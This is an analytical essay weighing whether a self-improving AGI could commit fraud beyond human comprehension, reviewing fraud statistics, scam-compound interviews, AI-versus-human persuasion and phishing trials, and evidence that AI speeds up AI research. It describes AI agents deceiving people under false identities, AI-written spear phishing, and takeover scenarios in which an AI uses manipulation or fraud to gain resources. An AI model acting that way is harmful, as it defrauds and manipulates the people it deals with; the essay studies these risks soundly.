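# Could a self-improving AGI orchestrate fraud at a scale beyond human comprehension? Arguments on both sides

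## The claim and the premises it rests on

Fraud means getting money or property by deceiving a person or an institution. In a common rental scam, someone copies photographs of a flat from an estate agent's website, advertises it at a tempting price, takes a deposit from a would-be tenant, and vanishes. The tenant sends the money willingly because they believe the lie. A bank is deceived in a similar way when it lends to a borrower who does not exist. Stealing by breaking into a system, for instance by guessing the tenant's banking password, requires neither a lie nor the victim's help, and is a different crime with different limits.

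Criminals now use generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, voices and video on request, to deceive more people more convincingly. A much bigger extrapolation is that if AI systems learned to build better AI systems, and those built better ones in turn, one of them might run fraud too large, too fast or too intricate for people to follow. Nobody has seen this happen. Whether it could depends at least as much on banks, police forces and victims as on computers.

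The extrapolation uses two terms from AI research, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, criticises the term as vague and recommends tracking specific abilities, since an AI could threaten a country's security and still be unable to fold clothes. Fraud also requires specific abilities, namely conversation, planning, forgery and some handling of payments. The paper calls superintelligence a more useful term and applies it to systems vastly more capable than people at virtually all tasks.

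In recursive self-improvement, an AI helps build a more capable AI, which then does the same. AI companies already have their own models do much of their programming and research, though people still take part. No one yet knows how far or how fast this process can go.

People easily confuse capability with scam capacity. Capability is how well a system performs tasks in tests, and scam capacity is the money an operation can take and keep in a given time. A swindler might use a highly capable AI to place a hundred excellent adverts a day for flats he does not own, but if his bank closes his only account after the third complaint, his scam capacity is about three deposits.

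### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that AI could help people run more fraud than human investigators can track. Human criminals still set up the operation and spend the proceeds, while AI does a growing share of the work.

The strong claim is that a self-improving AGI could run fraud on its own, using methods no person could understand. The AGI would be an agent, a model that pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools such as browsers, messages or payments. Even the person who started it might not know how the scheme works.

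Getting from the first claim to the second takes several extra assumptions. They are easier to see with the whole argument spelled out as eight premises:

1. Generative AI already makes fraud more effective. It lets a fraudster approach more people, in more languages, with better forgeries than before.
2. AI can improve itself far beyond today's level, and its skill at fraud would improve too. The second half needs its own defence, since a system could become far better at mathematics without becoming much better at deceiving a pensioner.
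3. Persuasive power keeps rising with capability. If persuasion has a ceiling somewhere near the best human swindlers, extra capability beyond that point gains a fraudster little.
4. No other stage of fraud holds back the total. A fraudster must also find victims, receive their payments and turn those into money to keep and spend (the cash-out), and the slowest stage, or bottleneck, limits the output of the whole.
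5. Victims and money do not run short. Any given scam would succeed with only so many people, its viable victims, and each of them can lose only what they own or can borrow.
6. Defenders do not keep pace. Banks, online platforms and police can use AI as well, so the premise concerns the gap between two sides that are both moving.
7. The result would be beyond human understanding. At its mildest this means too many cases for investigators to get through, and at its strongest a scheme that nobody could grasp even with years to study it.
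8. Someone would direct the system to commit fraud, or it would choose to. Willing criminals are easy to find, whereas the second possibility needs an account of why an AI would pursue money at all.

The weak claim rests mainly on premises 1, 4, 5 and 6. It does not need premise 2, because AI no better than today's, in the hands of enough criminals, might already generate more cases than investigators can open. It also does not need the strongest form of premise 7. A police unit that receives ten thousand reports a week and reads five hundred has lost track of the fraud, even if any officer could understand any one of the cases. A mild form of premise 3 is enough, since a machine that persuades about as well as a competent human swindler can compensate by attempting more frauds. Premise 8 needs little further support, because the weak claim already assumes that human criminals are involved.

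The strong claim depends on every premise from 2 onwards, and requires premises 2 and 7 to hold in their strongest form. Premise 1 supports it only as evidence of a trend, because a future AGI could be very good at fraud even if today's chatbots had contributed nothing to fraud.

An argument that needs this many premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose that each of the seven premises from 2 to 8 has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and that they are independent. The chance that all seven are true is then 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is invented, and the independence is doubtful, because an AI that had improved itself enormously would probably also be more persuasive and harder to defend against. Premises 2, 3 and 6 therefore tend to be true or false together. Premises 4 and 5 concern bank accounts and savings, which do not grow because a model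 has become cleverer, so if either premise were clearly false, the total would be capped even if all the others were true.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument combines two bodies of writing that have mostly developed separately. One consists of warnings about AI-assisted scams from police, banks and consumer agencies. These warnings concern existing tools and the criminals who use them, which are the subject of premise 1.

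The other half goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. His better-known version appeared in a 1965 paper based on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints the central passage. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

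Deceiving people is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine, as Good defined it, would be better at deceiving people than any human swindler. The definition leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine and how it would collect the money. Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later retellings can omit. In 1959 he had written that the important thing was to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. Premise 8 is in effect the assumption that the docility condition fails, or that the people the machine serves are criminals.

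The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed Good's idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* lists the six "superpowers" that Bostrom thinks would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Fraud is not listed separately, but it would rely on social manipulation and serve the same purpose as economic productivity, which is to fund a takeover. The summary also includes the claim that premise 2 relies on, that an AI with strong AI research skills might use them to build the social skills it lacked.

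A second idea from the same literature bears on premise 8. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) restates a widely held view that more power and resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Fraud is one way to get resources, but it is a separate question whether it would be attractive to a system that could also earn money honestly.

A few writers have brought the two halves close together. *AI can win a conflict against us* lists fraud, argument, intimidation and charm among the skills that a superintelligent AI could take to a superhuman level during an attempted takeover. In a post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. If he is right, some of the danger would arrive before AGI.

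*Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay by José Luis Ricón on his blog Nintil, assumes the opposite, that recursive self-improvement does not happen and that the AI manipulates people no better than the most skilled human con artist. Ricón still finds the system dangerous, because it is fast, forgets nothing and plans well. It could, for instance, launch several cryptocurrency projects at once, promote them through fake accounts and profit from them. He notes that people have already done each of these things, but the AI would do them in parallel and with greater skill.

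In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He is writing about the defeat of humanity rather than fraud, and his estimate rests on assumptions about costs that may prove wrong. But even a small fraction of those copies would be more fraudsters than any police force has ever faced. Together, Ricón and Karnofsky suggest a position between the weak claim and the strong one, in which the fraud is vast and largely automatic but a person could still understand each piece of it.

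In all these works, fraud is one skill or source of income among many. The combined argument, from self-improvement to fraud that nobody can comprehend, seems to have no standard statement, so a defender has to assemble it from these parts.

### Intelligence and power

Several of the premises face the objection that intelligence is not the same as power. People confuse the two partly because a popular definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Nintil uses a similar definition, under which the more intelligent of two systems, given equal resources and time, accomplishes more of its goals on average. If an AI's goal is to defraud people, then a more intelligent AI takes more money by definition,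 and premise 4 needs no evidence. The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, describes how an argument can switch in this way between cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals in general. He adds that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth held steady or fell slightly. The comparison is suggestive, but the computers of those decades did narrow calculations and could not hold a conversation.

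Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the distinction central to their essay "AI as Normal Technology". In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they divide intelligence into capability and power, and define power as the ability to change one's environment. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, places many of the limits on an AI's power outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A bank's rule that holds large transfers overnight is one such limit. A more capable AI might search harder for customers who won't be put off by the delay, but the rule and the staff who apply it would remain.

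Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep rising fast, so rapid progress in the laboratories does not by itself refute them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that superintelligent AI would change too much for the comparison with ordinary technologies to hold. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is also harder to apply to fraud, because much of it concerns how slowly honest organisations adopt new tools. Staff have to learn them, firms have to reorganise and legislatures have to change the law. A criminal gang can skip most of that, so the external limits on fraud are mainly the obstacles that other people put in its way.

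Katja Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that intelligence helps in gaining power, but so do money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness, and an AI may have little of any of these. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a modest gain for a large difference in test scores. Evidence about people is an incomplete guide to AI, however, because a person can't run a million copies of themselves. Grace is writing about human extinction, which she considers a reasonable concern, but she cannot see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

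Some of the advantages she lists matter less for fraud than others. Fraudsters fake trustworthiness, so an AI that lacks it may be able to fake it too. A bank account in a verifiable name is harder to fake, and an AI acting alone starts without one. The objection is therefore stronger against premise 4 than against premise 3, and it applies more to an AI working alone than to one whose human partner already has a passport and a bank account.

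## What generative AI has added to fraud so far

Premise 1, that generative AI already makes fraud more effective, is the easiest of the eight to check against records of real crimes. One of the fullest records comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the FBI collects reports of online crime. In 2025 the FBI began to label complaints that mention AI. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. They make up about 2.2 per cent of all 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3 per cent of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

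The average loss in complaints that mention AI is about $40,000, nearly twice the $20,699 average for all complaints. Most of the gap comes from the mix of crimes, so it doesn't show that AI doubles what a fraud brings in. Investment scams cost each victim far more than most other online crimes, and they make up about a fifth of the complaints that mention AI, compared with 7 per cent of all complaints. Without investment scams, the average loss is about $14,500 in complaints that mention AI and $13,100 in complaints overall.

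The table shows the five kinds of online fraud that cost Americans the most in 2025. The loss figures come from the FBI, and the growth rates come from the July update of *The Scam Economy* (2026), a study by the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a company's boss or supplier and asks its staff for a payment.

| Kind of fraud | Reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share | Change in losses since 2024 |
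|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% | +32% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% | +10% |
| Tech and customer support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% | +46% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929m | $19m | 2.0% | +38% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% | +97% |

Growth in fraud losses does not track the share of losses reported in complaints that mention AI. Losses to people posing as government officials nearly doubled, although such complaints accounted for less than 1% of them.

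### What a mention of AI can tell

The FBI applies the label to any complaint that contains a reference to AI, so the count depends on what victims noticed and thought to write down. A tenant who loses a deposit to a fake landlord cannot know whether a chatbot wrote the landlord's messages, so many such cases must be missing from the count. The count can also include frauds committed without AI. Someone who paid into a bogus fund that promised profits from an AI trading program would probably mention AI, even if a person wrote every word of the sales pitch.

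The FBI itself thinks the $632 million figure for AI-related investment scams is too low. It compares this with the more than $8 billion that people lost to investment scams of every kind, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The conclusion may well be right, but the comparison doesn't support it, because the gap would be just as large if the remaining scams had involved no AI.

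Even a perfect count of frauds that involved AI would not show how much fraud AI had caused. Suppose a swindler takes $10,000 from each of ten people a month, writing every message himself. He then starts using a chatbot and takes $10,000 from each of eleven people the next month. If all eleven somehow knew about the chatbot and complained to the FBI, it would record $110,000 in AI-related losses, although the chatbot had added only $10,000.

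Reported losses were growing faster in percentage terms before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 than they have since. They rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022, increases of 64 and 49 per cent. They then rose to $12.5 billion in 2023, $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025, increases of 21, 33 and 26 per cent. A jump after chatbots became widely available would have been some evidence that they were a cause. The annual increase in dollars did grow, from $2.7 billion in 2021 to $4.3 billion in 2025, so AI may have contributed something, but other factors were also pushing losses up. The Consumer Federation of America cites data from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in which losses to scams on social media have risen eightfold since 2020. More than half of the money that people reported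 losing in 2025 involved cryptocurrency.

### From $21 billion to $148 billion

Most fraud victims never complain to the FBI. To account for them, the Consumer Federation multiplies the $20.877 billion in reported losses for 2025 by 7.1 to get an estimate of $148.2 billion. The multiplier comes from a 2017 survey of 51,200 adults by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the statistical office of the US Justice Department. In that survey, 14 per cent of financial fraud victims, or about one in seven, had reported the crime to the authorities.

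In the first edition of its study, from March 2026, the Consumer Federation assumes that money goes unreported at the same rate as incidents, so that each reported dollar represents about seven lost. It acknowledges that people may be more likely to report large losses, in which case the estimate could be far too high. Suppose that ten of 100 victims lost $100,000 each and the other ninety lost $1,000 each, and that half of the first group but only a tenth of the second go to the police. Fourteen people have then reported, the same share as in the survey, and their losses add up to $509,000. Multiplying by 7.1 gives $3.6 million, but the 100 victims actually lost $1.09 million.

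The estimate could also be too low. A victim who told only the local police would count as having reported in the 2017 survey, but might not appear in the FBI's data. In a Pew Research Center poll from April 2025, 26 per cent of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack said they had contacted law enforcement. An FTC survey found that 2.6 per cent of victims reported to a government agency. Applying the first rate to the FBI's $21 billion gives about $80 billion, and applying the second gives about $800 billion. Given the Pew result and the doubt about large losses, the Consumer Federation's figure is better read as a rough middle guess, though the group calls it conservative.

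Applying the same multiplier to the $893 million in complaints that mention AI gives $6.3 billion. This estimate accounts for victims who told nobody, but not for those who reported a fraud without knowing that AI was involved. The Consumer Federation of America's press release for the update, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), mistakenly describes AI fraud as having "added another $6.3 billion", when that amount is already part of the $148.2 billion.

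### Inside the scam compounds

Fraudsters know how much AI they use better than their victims do. Some of the best evidence from the fraudsters' side concerns Southeast Asia, where crime syndicates run guarded compounds and force trafficked workers to deceive people online. The FBI holds such groups largely responsible for cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans a reported $7.2 billion in 2025. In a common form called romance-baiting, the fraudster builds emotional trust with the victim over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment.

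For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around such compounds between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 had been low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 were more senior and included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five victims. They found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the sample is more representative of people who got out than of the compounds as a whole.

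The insiders described three stages of work. Workers first contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or suspicious. They then spend weeks or months chatting with the rest, often posing as a wealthy and attractive admirer. Once a victim trusts this persona, the worker hands the conversation over to a senior colleague, who gets the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, the researchers worked out from floor plans and staffing data that 87 per cent did the first two stages. That is roughly 260 people holding scripted conversations by text, which language models do well. The paper's summary presents the 87 per cent as a share of scam labour in general, but it comes from this one division.

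The researchers began asking specifically about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish their messages, translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French, and draft replies. They also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls. A minority of the insiders described trials in which one worker used a model to keep up several conversations at once.

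Nobody reported a compound that had automated the trust-building stage, let alone the whole scam. Insiders said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models. They also said that experienced people would keep handling the final stage, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues nonetheless consider full automation inevitable. They point to falling prices and to police raids, which threaten a building full of workers more than they threaten a program. Their forecast concerns businesses that already make a great deal of money without full automation, and it conflicts with the insiders' view of the final stage.

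These interviews support the FBI's suspicion far better than its own comparison does. If workers across the compounds normally use ChatGPT every day, AI had some part in a large share of that $7.2 billion, many times more than the $893 million in complaints that mention AI. But a worker who translates his messages with ChatGPT might have used an older translation program two years earlier, when the syndicates were already stealing billions.

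### Ten people against four

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could build trust by itself. They recruited 36 volunteers, mainly from the lead author's university and its networks. Four took part only in a pilot and ten dropped out, which left 22 people, most of them graduates. The volunteers believed they were helping with research into how people form relationships online and would exchange WhatsApp messages with two other people for a week. One of the two was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

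Volunteers communicated with each partner only by text, for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners followed the same general plan for winning trust, which the researchers drew from real scam playbooks, but all the conversations stayed platonic. The human partners, who also came from the university, had six hours of training and took part as one of their ordinary work duties.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake trading platform a real scammer would ask a victim to install. Of the 22 volunteers, 46 per cent (about ten people) did what the AI asked and 18 per cent (about four) did what the human asked.

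The volunteers also filled in questionnaires on how much they trusted each partner, and the AI scored higher. For overall trust on the questionnaires, though not for the app, the paper gives a p-value of 0.007, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred such studies.

For the app, every volunteer received both requests, so the evidence could be anywhere from fairly convincing to weak, depending on how many people obeyed both. If the four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, six people obeyed only the AI and nobody obeyed only the human. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 per cent of the time. If nobody obeyed both, ten people obeyed only the AI and four obeyed only the human, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 per cent of the time.

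There are other reasons for caution. The human asked people to install a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with a different excuse, and some people have more use for one than for the other. The human partners were beginners who, as the paper acknowledges, lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. Real scammers would probably have done better. The human partners also had a job to do, whereas the AI was attentive all day. Volunteers sent the AI between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages, and several praised it as a good listener. Its advantage may have come from having endless time for each person rather than from special skill at persuasion. The distinction hardly matters to a syndicate, since a worker who handles dozens of victims can't give each of them that kind of attention either.

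Afterwards the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which. The paper attributes this to hindsight. A few people had become suspicious during the week, but nearly all of them accepted the AI's excuses. They had good reason to, because a university had told them that both partners were human, an assurance people don't have when a stranger messages them unexpectedly.

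The trial shows that a model from early 2025 could keep up a week of friendly conversation, under a false identity, with educated adults who mostly ended up liking it. It also makes it unlikely that the AI was much worse than a lightly trained person. It can't show how many people would have replied to the AI by choice, since the study required them to. Nobody lost any money either, and a person who would install a free app for a new friend might still refuse to send that friend $5,000.

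### Phishing trials

Researchers have done more tests on phishing, which means tricking people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, usually by email. Clicks are quick to measure and harmless in a trial. The field study *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) sent staged phishing emails inside a large educational organisation. Emails written by a language model worked about as well as those written by people, and sometimes better.

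The best-known trial came at the end of the same year. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities, supposedly to receive targeted marketing emails, and split them at random into four groups of about 25. In the group sent a lightly edited spam email, 12 per cent clicked the link, compared with 54 per cent in the group sent an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote to them individually. The click rate was 54 per cent when its emails went out unedited and 56 per cent when a person could correct the tool's work. This was a marked improvement on the year before, when studies had found that AI needed human help to match experts. The models used in the trial are now more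 than two years old.

The comparison was not quite even, because the experts wrote a single email for their whole group, an invitation to join a research project, while the AI tailored each message to its reader. The groups were also so small that a real difference of twenty percentage points between the experts and the AI could have gone undetected. In a fairer test, both sides would tailor their messages to the same people. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a pilot study of text messages with 25 targets, took that approach and described the existing evidence from such comparisons as limited.

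Heiding and colleagues found a much clearer difference in cost. When they did the tool's work by hand for four targets, the research and writing took about 34 minutes per person. The tool did it for about four cents. From this they calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. But the result depends on how often a click leads to money, and they could find no credible figure for crime, so they used the rates at which legitimate businesses turn interest into sales, which run from 0.6 to 7.9 per cent. At the high rate, a fraudster would recover the cost of building such a tool after about 2,900 targets, and at the low rate after about 54,000. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

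Older people lose more to online crime than any other age group in the FBI's figures, and students are a poor guide to how they behave. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent phishing emails written by several AI models to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, with each volunteer receiving between one and three. Twelve volunteers (11 per cent) clicked a link, a rate of about 4 per cent across the 268 emails.

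The two trials differ too much to show that older people are five times as careful as students. The emails to students were based on research about each person, while those to the older volunteers used shared templates. The older volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more cautious. Nobody sent them comparable emails written by people, so the 11 per cent cannot show whether AI made any difference. It does show that fairly generic chatbot emails can fool some older people, as emails from human fraudsters have for decades.

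Researchers have done less testing of this kind on phone fraud. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in scam calls, describes controlled experiments by Figueiredo and colleagues in which an automated caller got people to reveal sensitive information "at substantial rates". It adds that research on such systems has mostly measured whether the attacks work and what they cost, with little attention to how people judge a voice as they listen. In the FBI's data, distress scams, in which a caller may imitate the voice of a relative in trouble, account for a little over $5 million of AI-linked losses in 2025, compared with $632 million for investment scams. The distress-scam figure may be too low, because many people fooled by a cloned voice may never have found out that it was one.

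### What the AI companies and reporters have found

AI companies see some criminal use directly, because anyone who runs a scam through a commercial chatbot leaves a record with its provider. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI said it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks that used its models, and a report from Anthropic that describes similar work. These real cases confirm that criminals use the leading models, but they are less useful for measuring fraud. Some of the networks may not have committed fraud, and a count of networks doesn't show how much money each one took, or would have taken with other tools. The companies also can't monitor models that criminals download and run on their own computers.

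Reporters have independently confirmed part of what the compound insiders said. While Heiding and Lermen ran their trial, Reuters journalist Poppy McPherson documented cases in which gangs abducted people, held them in scam compounds in Southeast Asia and forced them to use language models on scam targets.

### Cheaper attempts, better attempts and more money

A fraudster's annual takings equal the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the average sum stolen per success. AI might raise any of the three, and the evidence for each is very different.

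The evidence that AI makes fraud attempts cheaper is strong where the work consists of research and writing. The difference between four cents and 34 minutes of skilled labour is too large for objections to the sample to matter. AI also makes translation cheaper, so fraudsters can target victims whose language they don't speak. For long conversations, however, the syndicates found trafficked workers cheaper than AI in 2024 and 2025. They may have been right, since an unpaid worker costs them little beyond food, housing and guards. Once running a model costs less than that, an AI would only have to match the workers to be worth using, and the seven-day trial suggests that it could come close.

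Whether AI makes fraud attempts more convincing depends on how good they were before. In the 2024 trial, tailored AI emails did far better than ordinary spam, so a fraudster who used to send crude mass emails could gain a lot. An expert fraudster would have saved time but gained almost nothing else. Only the trial by Gressel and colleagues found an AI clearly better than people at winning trust, and those people had six hours of training. This is enough for premise 1, because a fraudster no longer needs to write well to commit fraud competently.

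No study has measured whether AI leads to more money taken. Every trial stopped once people had clicked a link, installed an app or given up information, and nobody can tell from the loss figures how much would have been lost without AI. More attempts need not bring in proportionately more money. If a fraudster makes 10,000 attempts, succeeds with one in a thousand and gets $1,000 each time, he takes $10,000. With AI he might make 100,000 attempts, but if the extra ones go to people less likely to fall for the fraud and only one in five thousand now succeeds, he takes $20,000, just twice as much as before.

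Losses to business email compromise rose by 10 per cent in 2025, the slowest growth of the five costliest kinds of fraud, even though it depends heavily on official-sounding emails, which chatbots write quickly and well. This suggests that better writing alone was not enough to raise losses steeply. Growth may have been slow because companies have added checks on their payments, without which AI might have pushed losses much higher.

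Payment checks also protect individuals. An 85-year-old retired physician, one of the older volunteers who clicked on an AI-written email, told Heiding and Lermen that he had also recently fallen for a real phishing scam. He said he kept his money only because his bank declined the transaction.

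## Self-improvement and the skill of defrauding people

Premise 2 is that AI can improve itself far beyond today's level and that its skill at fraud would improve too. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI speeds up its own development, but they have hardly measured how its skill at fraud grows. The case for the second claim therefore depends mostly on how AI systems learn.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

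The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns research and development at the company that makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a clear right answer.

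The estimate is uncertain. On Anthropic's combined index of test scores, METR estimates that the growth rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, Anthropic's pace would be about 1.2 without AI.

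METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". A laboratory can apparently double its pace before AI can replace its researchers. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

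Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In an early November 2026 stock-market filing, which Cotra quotes, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and later that month it said it had. Cotra had already concluded from METR's figures that the company had met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

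METR also tracks AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months. A scammer who spends half an hour a day on one victim for eight weeks does 28 hours of work. A long scam may therefore no longer be too long for an AI to carry out, though success on programming tasks is a poor guide to success with a suspicious stranger.

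Real work is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares horizons extrapolated from test scores with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

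Faster progress this year doesn't guarantee even faster progress next year. Suppose an AI does all the research on its own successors and takes 12 months to double the amount of thinking and programming it can do in a month. The improved version works twice as fast, but the easy discoveries have already been made, so the next doubling takes more work. If it takes 1.5 times as much work, the AI finishes in 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months. If it takes three times as much, the AI needs 18 months.

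The rule is to multiply the time for the last doubling by the increase in work and divide by the increase in speed. The table applies it to four invented cases.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Speed-up from each doubling | Months for doublings 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 |
| 2 times | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 times | 2 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 |
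| 1.5 times | 1.46 times | 12, 12.3, 12.6, 12.9, 13.2 |

When each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last and doubles the speed, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than 48 months. This is Good's intelligence explosion, although some physical limit would stop it in practice. When each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the AI keeps improving itself, but ever more slowly. An AI that builds better AI could lead to either outcome, depending on how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

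The last row adds the objection that researchers need computing power (compute) to test their ideas in experiments. In a July 2026 note on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, Thomas Kwa of METR uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Kwa (2026) stresses that the modelling is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree with it. With the same number of chips, doubling the labour makes research only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. This limit turns the explosion in the first row into a slight slowdown in the last, even though both rows assume that ideas get harder to find at the same rate.

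A stricter bottleneck would limit progress even more. In Kwa's example, a researcher spends half her time writing code and gets no help with the other half. If each half is useless without more of the other, even infinitely fast coding can only double her output. Kwa argues that research at Anthropic isn't like this, because contributors there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, more than such a limit would allow. From the same figure, he calculates that each researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done, which makes R&D about 1.8 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. However, Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa's argument also covers only coding and the rest of a researcher's job, so it doesn't show how much a shortage of chips would slow research.

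The usual reply is that the supply of chips is growing. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which by itself would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year. In the last row of the table, tripling the number of chips after the first year would cut the second doubling from 12.3 months to about 7.5. A better AI might also waste fewer experiments. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), Benjamin Todd describes a test in which models design experiments to reach a given result with as little compute as possible, and says that scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. But the supply of chips depends on factories and power stations that take years to build, and on investors who will keep paying for them.

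Compute may already explain much of the speed-up at Anthropic. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the chips used to train the models, did not cause it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks instead at the chips used for experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more chips, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In the simple sum above, the company's pace without AI would then be more than 1.5 rather than 1.2. He infers the extra chips partly from Anthropic's incentives, so his argument is a better reason to doubt the 80 per cent figure than to replace it.

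Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion, that if the acceleration in progress compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She reasons that because labour is only one ingredient of progress, AI must have made researchers' labour about four to nine times as valuable to double the overall pace, and perhaps ten times now that the easier ideas have gone. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, but self-reports are unreliable. In an earlier METR experiment that Kwa recalls, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

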